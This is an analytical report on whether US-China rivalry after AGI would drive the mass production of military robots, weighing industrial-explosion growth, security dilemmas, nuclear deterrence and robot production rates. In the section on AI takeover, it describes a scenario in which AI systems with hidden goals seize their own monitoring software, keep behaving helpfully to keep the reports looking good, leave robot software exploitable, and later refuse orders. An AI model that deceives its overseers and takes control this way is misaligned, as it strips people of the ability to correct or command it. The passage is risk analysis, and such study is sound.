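# Would US-China Rivalry Force the Mass Production of Military Robots After AGI?

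## The question and the ideas behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Suppose AGI exists, and companies in the United States and China have put it in charge of factories where robots assemble more robots. Most of the machines these factories make dig foundations, load trucks or work in the next factory. Each government can let this growth continue, or it can order drones and armed ground robots from the same factories now, in case the other side has already done so.

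Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, described how that choice might go in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Governments that distrust each other would authorize a robot industry to avoid falling behind, and that industry would then let them build robot forces very quickly. If he is right, rivalry between two countries could produce forces with far larger arsenals than any army has ever had and almost no human soldiers.

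### From AGI to robots

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in how much ability they require. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) defines it as a system that can be given a task, as a skilled contractor would be, and expected to do it competently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) requires performance at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and neither definition requires a robot.

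Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that the robots follow anyway. Doing every remote job, from mechanical engineering to animation, already requires real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and a system that can do all of these has the skills to operate machinery. Technicians have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, but a human operator made sense only where a person could not go in, whereas AGI would supply the operator cheaply. MacAskill and Moorhouse have a lower opinion of current robots, whose general dexterity they compared in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person, but they too name control and cost as the main barriers and expect progress on both. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labor pays for itself in six weeks.

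Cheap robots matter so much for growth because they would remove a limit that every economy so far has faced, the supply of workers. If a workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists buys ten more lathes but can't find ten more machinists, the new lathes stand idle. A country can likewise build more machines, but, in Binder's words, "you cannot manufacture new workers". So Americans consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment. If the machinists are robots, the owner can buy ten more lathes and ten more robots, and output doubles. If the workshop also makes lathes and robots, it can supply its own expansion, and each expansion is bigger than the last. Growth then depends on how long the whole system of mines, power plants, chip plants and factories takes to build a copy of itself.

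An *industrial explosion* is very fast growth of physical output once machines can do the labor of building more machines. Binder puts the *doubling time*, the time output takes to double, at roughly a year for a fully automated economy. He assumes no new inventions and no AI smarter than people. Fast growth does not require machines to do every job. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow about twentyfold before labor ran short again.

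Most of that output could have nothing to do with war, so this report separates the robot buildout from the military buildup. The *robot buildout* is the expansion of robots, factories and power supply across the whole economy, for any purpose. The *military buildup* is the part of it that armed forces order: drones, ground robots, interceptors and the systems that direct them. A country could have an enormous robot buildout and a small military buildup, and it would still have a lot of *convertible capacity*, meaning civilian factories or robots that a government could switch to military use in weeks or months.

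### Four links

The claim that rivalry would force the mass production of military robots has four parts:

1. Industrial capacity grows fast after AGI.
2. A rival's growth creates a military threat.
3. Governments answer that threat at once, with large orders.
4. Nobody can tell civilian robot production from military production any longer.

Each of these can fail while the others hold.

Government restrictions on robots could prevent or delay fast growth. Binder thinks governments will slow it but doubts they can stop it, because the profits would be enormous, almost any country could host an automated economy, and countries that refused would fall behind.

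Growth would become threatening if it widened the gap between rivals. A *lead* is the time by which one country is ahead of its rival in AI or robot production, and with faster growth, even a small lead would open a larger gap than before. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Whether that amounts to a military threat depends a great deal on nuclear weapons, because a government that can destroy its attacker's cities may not care how many drones the attacker owns. Shulman, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, expects a large enough industrial gap to undo even that protection.

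Even if the threat is real, a government still has to decide when to order the robots. If output doubles every year, a country that spends three years building factories ends up with eight times the capacity to make weapons. A government that expects no war before then has a good reason to buy machine tools instead of drones, while one that fears an attack next month has a good reason to buy the drones first. Shulman himself told Patel that a country a year or two ahead could hold back and keep its breathing room, and that the pressure to take risks comes when the others draw close. People usually claim that rivalry would force mass production at once, and the timing is probably the weakest part of that claim. Whether it holds depends on how even the race is and on what each side knows about the other.

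Whether inspectors can tell a weapons plant from a plant that makes warehouse machines matters for arms control, though armies could get their robots either way. If inspectors can, two governments could agree to limit only the military buildup and let the wider robot buildout continue. If they can't, each government has to treat all of the other's industry as a possible arsenal, which makes the threat look larger and an agreement harder to write.

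A sequence like this can easily seem more convincing than it should, because each step sounds plausible once the one before it is assumed. Someone who gave a 70 percent chance to fast growth, 70 percent to a military threat if growth is fast, and 70 percent to large and immediate orders if there is a threat would have to give all three happening together a chance of about 34 percent.

### Why an automated military matters for AI takeover

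The researchers who raised this question were mostly concerned about *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain control of the means of force or of government against the will of the people they were meant to serve. The question would be worth studying even without that risk, because more weapons and more fear make war more likely.

In the version Shulman gave Patel, the decisive failure happens early and nobody notices it. He assumes that the AI systems have come to want something other than what their developers intended. They take control of the computers they run on, including the software that is supposed to monitor and correct them. They then keep helping and do nothing hostile. The reports look good, and people go on building chip plants, robots and, if the rivalry seems to require them, weapons. One day the government gives an order to its largely automated military, and the military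 does not carry it out. By then the robot force, which may be only months old, is far larger than anything humans control directly, so people have no force that can oppose it.

Patel objected that nobody would be naive enough to give a single AI system access to all the robots. Shulman replied that in this scenario AI systems have also designed the robots' software and left it vulnerable from the bottom up. He added that the robots need not belong to an army, because civilian machines might be enough for a takeover if AI operates all of industry. A military buildup would still make a takeover easier in at least two ways, since it supplies machines built to overpower people and leaves fewer human soldiers to oppose them.

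The scenario requires both hidden aims and a failure of computer security, and either might not happen. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he considers takeover a serious risk but not his median outcome. A perfectly obedient army of machines would create a different problem. Rulers have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder expects people to lose political power once the state no longer needs them as either.

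A government could try to avoid all this by keeping people in charge of its weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) argues that it would then lose its wars, whether people are "in the loop" and approve each attack or "on the loop" and watch, able to step in. This is a prediction about wars that no one has fought. Shulman does offer practical reasons to take it seriously: no country can assign a human operator to each of a hundred billion insect-sized drones, and a drone has to act alone wherever an enemy can block its radio.

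Armies were automating long before anyone expected AGI, and that automation carries much less of this risk. When human engineers and factory workers build military robots, the number of robots can grow only about as fast as human industry. People repair the machines and see them fail in exercises. Most of the force is still human, so a robot that stops following orders is a malfunction that the soldiers around it can deal with. After AGI, AI systems would design, build and maintain the robots, and perhaps inspect them too.

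The other difference is time. Shulman thinks people's ability to respond would depend hugely on whether AI takes twenty years or two to go from a small share of economic activity to nearly all of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem of technology advancing ten times faster than usual by imagining the past century's changes arriving at their actual pace in a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

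### How near AGI is

Informed forecasters disagree about this by more than twenty years.

The forecasts at the early end come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that sharply shortened its estimates on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial and deliberate slowdown. They mean AI that a company would choose on its own over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is closer to AGI as defined above, will arrive before 2028.

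A report by METR, which measures AI capabilities, moved them most. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is now making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speedup this large by November a probability of under 4 percent. AI may be moving faster than the boldest forecasters thought, or the date may depend heavily on one estimate, and probably both are partly true. But the date does not depend on METR alone. Lifland and colleagues got late 2027 when they extrapolated from the share of research tasks that Anthropic reports having automated, and mid-2028 when they used self-reported gains in researchers' productivity.

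If METR's numbers are right, the speedup is also five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. They thought 2027 was the most likely year when they published, and their median dates were somewhat later, but readers often took the title for a firm prediction.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a much later date. The institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert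 gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year is 2047.

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definition, and some from timing, since the panel answered months before METR's report. But the panel also seems to underestimate the pace of AI progress. Its experts' median forecast in the same survey was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated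 it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. These results are a reason to lean toward earlier dates than the panel's, though they don't show that 2050 is wrong.

Robot armies and robot factories would also take time to build after AGI arrived. Binder expects the economy's total production to take several years to double for the first time, because today's industry has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools that make them.

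Nobody has seen two rival powers go through an industrial explosion, so all the evidence about how they would behave is indirect. It consists of strategic theory, models of production, scenarios and tabletop exercises, past mobilizations, what robot makers and armies do now, and the record of arms control.

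## Strategic theory: why a rival's robots could compel a response

Shulman told Patel that if industry, technology and therefore military power grew extraordinarily fast in one great power and not in another, the one that stayed out of the expansion "would be helpless" against the other. This first step of his argument doesn't depend on either country's intentions. A government could believe that its rival is peaceful today and still not want to risk the country's safety on the rival staying that way.

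People in each country argue that it must not fall behind, and some argue that it needs forces vastly superior to its rival's. Both governments then authorize a robot industry, which can soon produce weapons. A country with a comfortable lead can still delay building weapons, but as the others catch up, Shulman expects the kind of "negative-sum thinking" that has led to wars before.

He made all of this conditional on distrust. The United States, the European Union, Russia and China would all prefer that AI not overthrow their governments, and he thinks it would be sensible for them to give each other credible assurances about racing. Some other writers on AI strategy have described the mass production of drones and robots as nearly inevitable, which is a stronger claim than his reasoning supports.

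The argument also supports the robot buildout better than the military buildup. The helpless country in his example has no robot industry. A country that has the industry but hasn't ordered weapons is much better off, because it can convert its factories to respond. Fear of helplessness is therefore a strong reason to build factories but a weaker reason to order weapons right away. How much weaker depends on how fast a government can notice that its rival has started making weapons and switch its own factories over.

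Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more hawkish version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), starting from technology rather than the number of factories. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would supply perhaps a billion scientists, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's 20- or 30-year technological lead over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but lost the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. Robot factories would also add numbers, and he imagines millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

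Aschenbrenner also thinks a country can "cash in" part of its lead to make AI safer. If the United States were two years ahead, it could stop for six months in the middle of the AI boom to check that its systems are safe, but if it were only two months ahead, he expects it would race on without any margin for safety. Shulman treats the distrust between the rivals as the problem to fix. Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty between evenly matched rivals is fanciful, and he wants the United States to stay well ahead and then offer terms.

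### What a lead is worth

Both versions rely on compounding. If the two economies grow at the same rate, a country that stays a fixed length of time ahead produces a fixed multiple of its rival's output.

| Growth of both economies | Leader's output with a two-month lead | Leader's output with a two-year lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 percent a year | 1.005 times the rival's | 1.06 times the rival's |
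| Doubling every year | 1.12 times | 4 times |
| Doubling every three months | 1.6 times | 256 times |

The bottom row is an extreme case, though Shulman did discuss with 80,000 Hours a machine economy that might copy itself every few months.

The gap widens if the growth rates differ. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 150 percent a year while the other grows by 100 percent, the faster one is 25 percent larger after one year (2.5 / 2 = 1.25) and about nine times as large after ten (1.25^10 ≈ 9.3).

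A country that misses the expansion altogether does far worse. If it keeps growing at 3 percent a year while its rival doubles every year, the rival is ten times as large after three and a half years, a hundred times after seven and a thousand times after a little more than ten. Shulman's word "helpless" fits this country much better than one that is two years behind but growing as fast as its rival.

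A government with a long lead can also notice late that its rival is arming and still catch up quickly. Suppose the rival turns all its factories over to weapons, the leader does the same six months later, and neither economy grows while it is arming. If the leader has four times the rival's output, it matches the rival's stock of new weapons two months after it starts. If it has only 12 percent more output, which is what a two-month lead gives it if output had been doubling every year, catching up takes about four years. This is probably the best way to understand Shulman's breathing room.

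Arming early can also leave a country with fewer weapons when war comes, because factories that are making drones are not building more factories. Suppose output doubles every year while all of it goes into expansion, and stays flat once the factories switch to weapons. If war is five years away, a country that arms from today will have made weapons equal to five years of today's output. A country that expands for three and a half years and then arms for a year and a half will have made 17 years' worth. The best time to switch is about 17 months before the war, so only a government that expected war sooner than that would do best to switch all its factories to weapons now.

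Compounding alone favors building factories first and military robots later. But no government knows when its next war will start, and until a country that waits switches to making robots, it has only its old forces to protect its new factories. The case for immediate mass production must therefore rest on fear of what the other side will do in the meantime.

### Two governments that would both rather hold back

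In a *security dilemma*, what one state does to feel safer makes its rival less safe, so both arm even if neither wants a war. Robert Jervis, the political scientist who wrote the standard account in 1978, thought the dilemma was worst when attack is easier than defense and when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

Offensive and defensive robots would be hard to tell apart, since a ground robot that can guard a border can also cross it. It is less clear whether robots would favor the attacker. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon guesses that they would favor the defender. Better sensors and aim do the most harm to the side that has to leave cover and cross open ground. Missile interceptors look defensive, but a country with enough of them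 could attack without fearing retaliation, so its rival has to treat them as a threat.

One can model each government's choice as a small game in which it either builds (orders a large robot force now) or holds (leaves its factories in civilian use). The numbers are invented. They give the value of each outcome to the country choosing, and higher is better.

| | Rival holds | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
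| Hold | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 4 | 1 |

If its rival holds, a country gets 4 by building and 3 by holding. If its rival builds, it gets 1 by building and 0 by holding. Building is better for each country whatever the other does, so both build and get 1 each, when both would have gotten 3 by holding. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Shulman called it a foolish one when speaking with Patel.

A lot depends on the 4, the value of having a robot army when the rival has none. Shulman worries that such an army might not obey. Suppose fear of losing control lowers that value to 2. Building is still better if the rival builds, but holding is now better if the rival holds, by 3 to 2. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds. Holding is then worth 3*p* on average, and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding is better when *p* is more than one half.

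That game is much more hopeful, but two frightened governments can still both build, even though each would have held if it had been surer of the other. The threshold also depends heavily on the invented payoffs. If having a robot army without a rival is worth 2.5, the other side has to be more than two-thirds likely to hold. At 3 or above, no amount of trust is enough to make holding the better choice. So a government that worries only a little about losing control will act just like one that doesn't worry at all.

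Governments may well worry only a little about losing control of their robots. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. A government that held back would also still be in danger if its rival lost control of its own robots.

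The game also gives each side only one move, whereas real governments would watch each other and respond. If both have convertible capacity, a country that builds alone may keep its advantage for only a few months before the other follows, and such a short advantage is worth far less than 4. Secrecy would make it last longer. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, thinks the dangerous period is when neither side can tell how far the other has got, and that a faster, more open race might be safer than a slow, opaque one. Miles Brundage, another contributor, disagrees because he thinks speed makes countries and companies cut corners, and that fierce competition doesn't usually make them more open.

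### A promise that a growing country can't make

Two governments that both want to avoid a war could, in principle, agree on how to divide whatever they are disputing. In 1995 Fearon gave a general explanation of why they sometimes can't, the *commitment problem*, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Robert Powell later showed that several other explanations of war depend on the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

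Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 a year for the next five years. One is growing slowly and has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 10 percent chance from next year on, once the other country's factories have multiplied. A war costs each side 20.

If the slow country attacks now, it can expect 60 percent of 500, minus the 20 it would lose by fighting, which is 280. The fast country can expect 180. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 300 to 200. But the slow country can receive at most 100 in the first year, so at least 200 of its 300 would have to come later. By then it could expect only 20 from a war, which is 10 percent of the remaining 400, minus the same loss of 20. The fast country would therefore have no reason to keep a promise to hand over the 200, so the slow country attacks now.

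An industrial explosion would be an extreme case of this, because power could shift as much in two years as it used to shift in a generation. It may also explain why governments would order robots at once, when expanding their factories first would let them build more later. The slower country has reason to arm and act while its forces are still strong enough to matter. The faster country can foresee this, so it has reason to arm before its factories have finished growing, even though the same weapons would be much cheaper later.

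Aschenbrenner's plan is weak here because it relies on a promise from the country that is growing stronger. Once the United States is clearly winning, he would have it promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for a regime of safety rules and nonproliferation. He expects China to accept because it will know that it can't win. But a country that expects to lose has the strongest reason to act early, and he says himself in a footnote to *Situational Awareness* that there will be a big incentive to disable the enemy's superintelligence clusters before they produce drone swarms or missile defenses. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war.

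AI could conceivably solve the commitment problem too. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might let countries bind themselves in ways they can't now and help monitor agreements. Shulman agrees that AI could help countries verify each other's intentions, except in his takeover scenario, where the AI systems both governments would rely on are already working for themselves.

### Nuclear weapons

If each side in the example would lose 300 by fighting instead of 20, the slow country would gain nothing on average by attacking, and any peace would be better. The main objection to the whole argument is that a war between the United States and China would already be that destructive.

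Fearon objects, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, that even massive growth from AGI would give a country no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, in the sense of being able to take its territory. Before 1945 a state's safety depended on the size of its forces compared with its enemy's, and therefore on its economy. Nuclear weapons ended that for the states that have them, because those states can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea is quite secure against invasion even though it has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy. Fearon compares older conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and says conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can win.

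Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still can't force Russia to give way on anything Russia cares about enough. If output doubled every year, a country would need a lead of almost four years to open a gap that large.

In the game, secure nuclear weapons raise the value of holding while the rival builds, because the country that holds can survive. If building alone is still worth 2 but the value of holding alone rises from 0 to 0.8, holding is the better choice when the rival is more than about 17 percent likely to hold, down from 50 percent. So the argument for immediate mass production works only if governments don't trust their own deterrent or if robots and AI can break it.

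Deterrence depends on a *second strike*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Lalwani lists three ways to take that ability away from a rival: destroy all its weapons at once, cut the communications that would carry the order to launch, or shoot down whatever it launches.

To destroy all the weapons, an attacker has to find the submarines. Shulman told Patel that AI might do this by interpreting sensor data better than people can. In Winter-Levy's description, software would combine data from sonar, detectors that sense how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and satellite radar that looks for faint wakes on the surface, while underwater drones patrolled continuously. He doubts that this would be enough. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks almost all radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.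 A defender can also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. During the Cold War the United States became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for a time, partly because they had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but it was never good enough to get them all, and one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Fearon relays a suggestion that if submarines ever became easy to find in the oceans, countries could put their missile submarines in lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

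Truck-mounted missiles look like an easier problem for AI, but even a country with much worse AI than its rival could use cheap countermeasures. Intelligence agencies have more images than their analysts can look at, China parades the launchers through Beijing, and good software could shrink the area that an attacker has to search and bombard. The defender could respond by putting netting over roads, using decoy trucks, moving the launchers at night or driving them faster.

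An attacker would also need everything to work on the same day. If a strike had to destroy a hundred submarines and launchers, and had an independent 99 percent chance against each, it would have about a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real targets, so the attacker couldn't know whether the 99 percent figure was right. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept without question an AI system's claim to know where every Chinese nuclear weapon is, which seems unlikely.

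Fewer experts make confident claims about attacks on nuclear communications. American nuclear command uses more than 150 systems, and Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on such networks the most likely way for AI to matter and the hardest to assess. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation, because British submarines, for example, carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the country no longer exists.

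Robot factories would matter most in missile defense. According to Winter-Levy, the systems now under discussion in Washington might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Aschenbrenner argues that cost would stop mattering because robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each missile. This is plausible, since an economy that has doubled five times could buy 32 such systems with the share of its output that one costs today.

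But the rival's factories would be growing too. With four times the rival's output, a leader wins this contest only if stopping a warhead or a decoy costs less than four times as much as building one, and Winter-Levy says that decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. The defense could become affordable against a country that missed the expansion and produces a hundredth or a thousandth as much as the leader. Even then, the weaker country wouldn't have to use missiles. Fearon points out that smugglers bring enormous quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders, and a small nuclear device could travel the same way. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, that no missile defense would stop.

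The nuclear objection is strong for a rival that is two years behind but much weaker for one that the expansion has left far behind. It also depends on the weaker side having time to respond. Lalwani says that a very fast takeoff in AI could change the answer. A government can put up netting and decoys within weeks, but new submarines take years today, and robot factories would shorten that time mostly for the country that has them.

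Fearon is also reluctant to reason about superintelligence, because nobody can say what it could do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans would defeat them. That is a fair point, but it doesn't tell us how probable the threat is. The Institute for Law & AI remains unsure for similar reasons. It thinks Aschenbrenner could be right that AGI would nullify deterrence, but that nuclear arsenals might also turn out to be quite resistant.

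Nuclear weapons may not prevent a military buildup even if deterrence holds. Fearon expects a country whose second-strike capability looked weaker to restore it by building more weapons and different ones, which would be an arms race with its own dangers. He also thinks an early user of AGI could seize territory that the other side would not risk nuclear war over, and mentions a possible Chinese attempt to knock out American forces in the first phase of an attack on Taiwan. A government that fully trusted its nuclear deterrent could still want a very large number of drones for a war like that.

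And a government might not trust it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. If they think a rival is about to neutralize their deterrent, they may act on that belief, even if the engineers know it can't be done.

### Smarter armies still need supplies

Nuclear weapons aside, an army with AGI might still not beat one without it as easily as Aschenbrenner thinks. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Weisiger (2025) argues that people overstate the advantage of developing AGI first. AGI would make better and faster decisions than human generals, but he sees limits to how much either improvement would help.

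Better decisions help less than one would expect, because a competent enemy avoids being predictable. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was a gamble, even if it looks like genius now. French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might pick the best available gamble, but it could still lose. And if every way through a well-prepared defense in depth involves heavy losses, no amount of intelligence can find one that doesn't.

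Speed might help more, since drone swarms could overwhelm a local defense by reacting faster than people can. But in Ukraine, each side has countered every innovation by the other, with measures such as targeted jamming and nets. Weapons that give one side an advantage also attract fire, and they don't last long in a war between advanced armies. An army that relied on AGI would have to replace its machines constantly, and the rate of replacement would limit what it could do.

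This last point is a problem for Weisiger's conclusion, because an industrial explosion removes that limit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two ways superintelligence could give an advantage to whoever gets it first: a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms every enemy system, and a vast increase in industrial productivity that shifts the balance of power. Weisiger's arguments against the wonder weapon are good, but they are much weaker against a rival that makes ordinary drones in enormous numbers and can lose nine out of ten. If anything, heavy battlefield losses are a reason to order more machines and order them early.

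He also doubts that victory on the battlefield would bring political control, and points to Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States did not lack military power. Patel raised the same objection with Shulman, who thinks those wars would have gone differently with AI. American forces could destroy anything they could find, but they couldn't watch every person. Billions of smartphones, with AI to go through the recordings, would make that possible. A government might not want to rule a conquered country this way, but it's risky to rely on the occupier having too few people to watch everyone.

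### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists hope to use the fear of a rival's dominance as a safeguard. Under their proposal, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each power would threaten to sabotage any AI project that looked close to giving its owner control over the others, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centers. If the threat were credible, no power would try to gain that control.

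Whether the threat could work depends on a chain of premises. The first in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is that China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it almost totally, so that either the Communist Party loses power or the country stops being a great power. This is very close to Shulman's claim about the helpless country. The nuclear objection weakens it in the same way, because a government that believes its nuclear missiles protect it has little reason to risk a war over another country's computers.

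Rendall and colleagues doubt the later steps too. It isn't clear that cyberattacks would work, and a strike on data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that the other side's AI was improving itself very fast.

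Mueller argues that a country can discourage a rival from attacking by hardening and hiding its facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed, by threatening to retaliate, or by offering the rival something worth having, such as shared technology. The threat to retaliate is weakest against covert sabotage, because the victim may not be able to prove who did it.

The threat of sabotage looks badly timed for limiting robots, because it would be most useful before the robot buildout starts. While AI is still in development, a saboteur has relatively few targets, mostly large data centers. After AGI, the number of factories may double every year, and a saboteur would have to destroy new ones faster than robots could build them, or somehow disable the AI that runs them all. The threat could also bring the military buildup forward, because a government that expects sabotage has a good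 reason to order interceptors and guard robots for its data centers, and its rival would have to decide whether those were only for defense.

### Whether there is a race to escalate

All of this assumes two governments that are racing or about to race. Rendall and colleagues, who published their paper in October 2026, think this is far from clear. They see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the other side could win, the race could trigger a war, and people could lose control of the AI. Arms races have always carried the first two. The third is new, and they think it could be the worst, because the winner would have had less time to work on safety.

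They also doubt that a winner would use its lead to improve safety. The Trump administration has said that it wants global AI dominance and, in their view, has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would do what people want. A government with a two-year lead could slow down, but it could also use the time for something else.

They find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. Neither country has the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and companies associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. This is decent evidence about China's public behavior but weaker evidence about its plans, since a government that meant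 to race in secret would look much the same from outside. It also concerns a race for better AI, not orders for robots, and a country could order many robots without caring about superintelligence.

Still, each side's beliefs about the other could matter more than the truth. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is already racing. In the game with the 50 percent threshold, building is Beijing's better choice once it puts the chance that the United States will hold below one half. An American president who promises to win signals to Beijing that the United States is unlikely to hold.

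## Models of how fast orders could become robots

A government can get only the robots its factories can make, even if it is certain its rival is racing. Researchers have estimated how fast the number of factories could grow while people run them and once robots do. The difference between the two rates affects what a government should order first.

### While people build the robots

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated the slower speed in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so manufacturers face almost unlimited demand and can raise all the money they need. They also assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers still run everything, and that robots don't help build other robots. Their estimates therefore cover roughly the first three years of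 a boom, and are probably too low even for those years if AI is good at running factories.

The last two columns below give the yearly production rates they think the world could reach by the end of 2030 if demand jumps at the end of 2027.

| Robot type | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | End of 2030, achievable | End of 2030, with aggressive expansion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
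| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no estimate | no estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuums | 33 million | 3.5 years | no estimate | no estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The humanoid trend is less solid than it looks, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing, but it has held so far. If output had kept doubling every six months, manufacturers would have shipped about 21,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives counts of 19,100 and "more than 22,000" from two research firms, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese vendors. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports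 that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000, or 97 percent of the world total. The counts differ by a factor of two even though companies advertise and sell these robots openly.

Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth in output before and after six past shocks to see how much a sudden need could speed up production. A figure of 2.8 means that each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last column shows the figure after the shock divided by the figure before it.

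| Case | Growth before | Growth after | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US fighter planes, World War II | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, World War II | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, World War II | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, World War II | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| World production of first-person-view drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

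Denain and Rivière take a speedup of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable, leaving out rubber and drones. Applied to today's trends, this speedup gives doubling times of five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for the mature types. The range could easily be wrong, since it rests on four cases. The drone row also looks odd, because they say elsewhere that production of these video-piloted drones grew from artisan workshops to over 2 million a year. But every case in the table is war production, so the comparison probably suits a military buildup better than the civilian boom they had in mind.

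Growth like this can't start on the day of the order, because the factories don't exist yet. With unlimited money, a Chinese company could probably finish a robot factory in six to nine months, instead of the usual ten to twelve. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, so if both governments ordered new factories on the same day, China's would open more than a year earlier. The United States could avoid most of that delay only by converting car plants and giving up the cars they make. Ford took only eight to ten months to switch a large plant in Louisville from gasoline to electric vehicles. Finding workers would be easier than building the factories. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories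 and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

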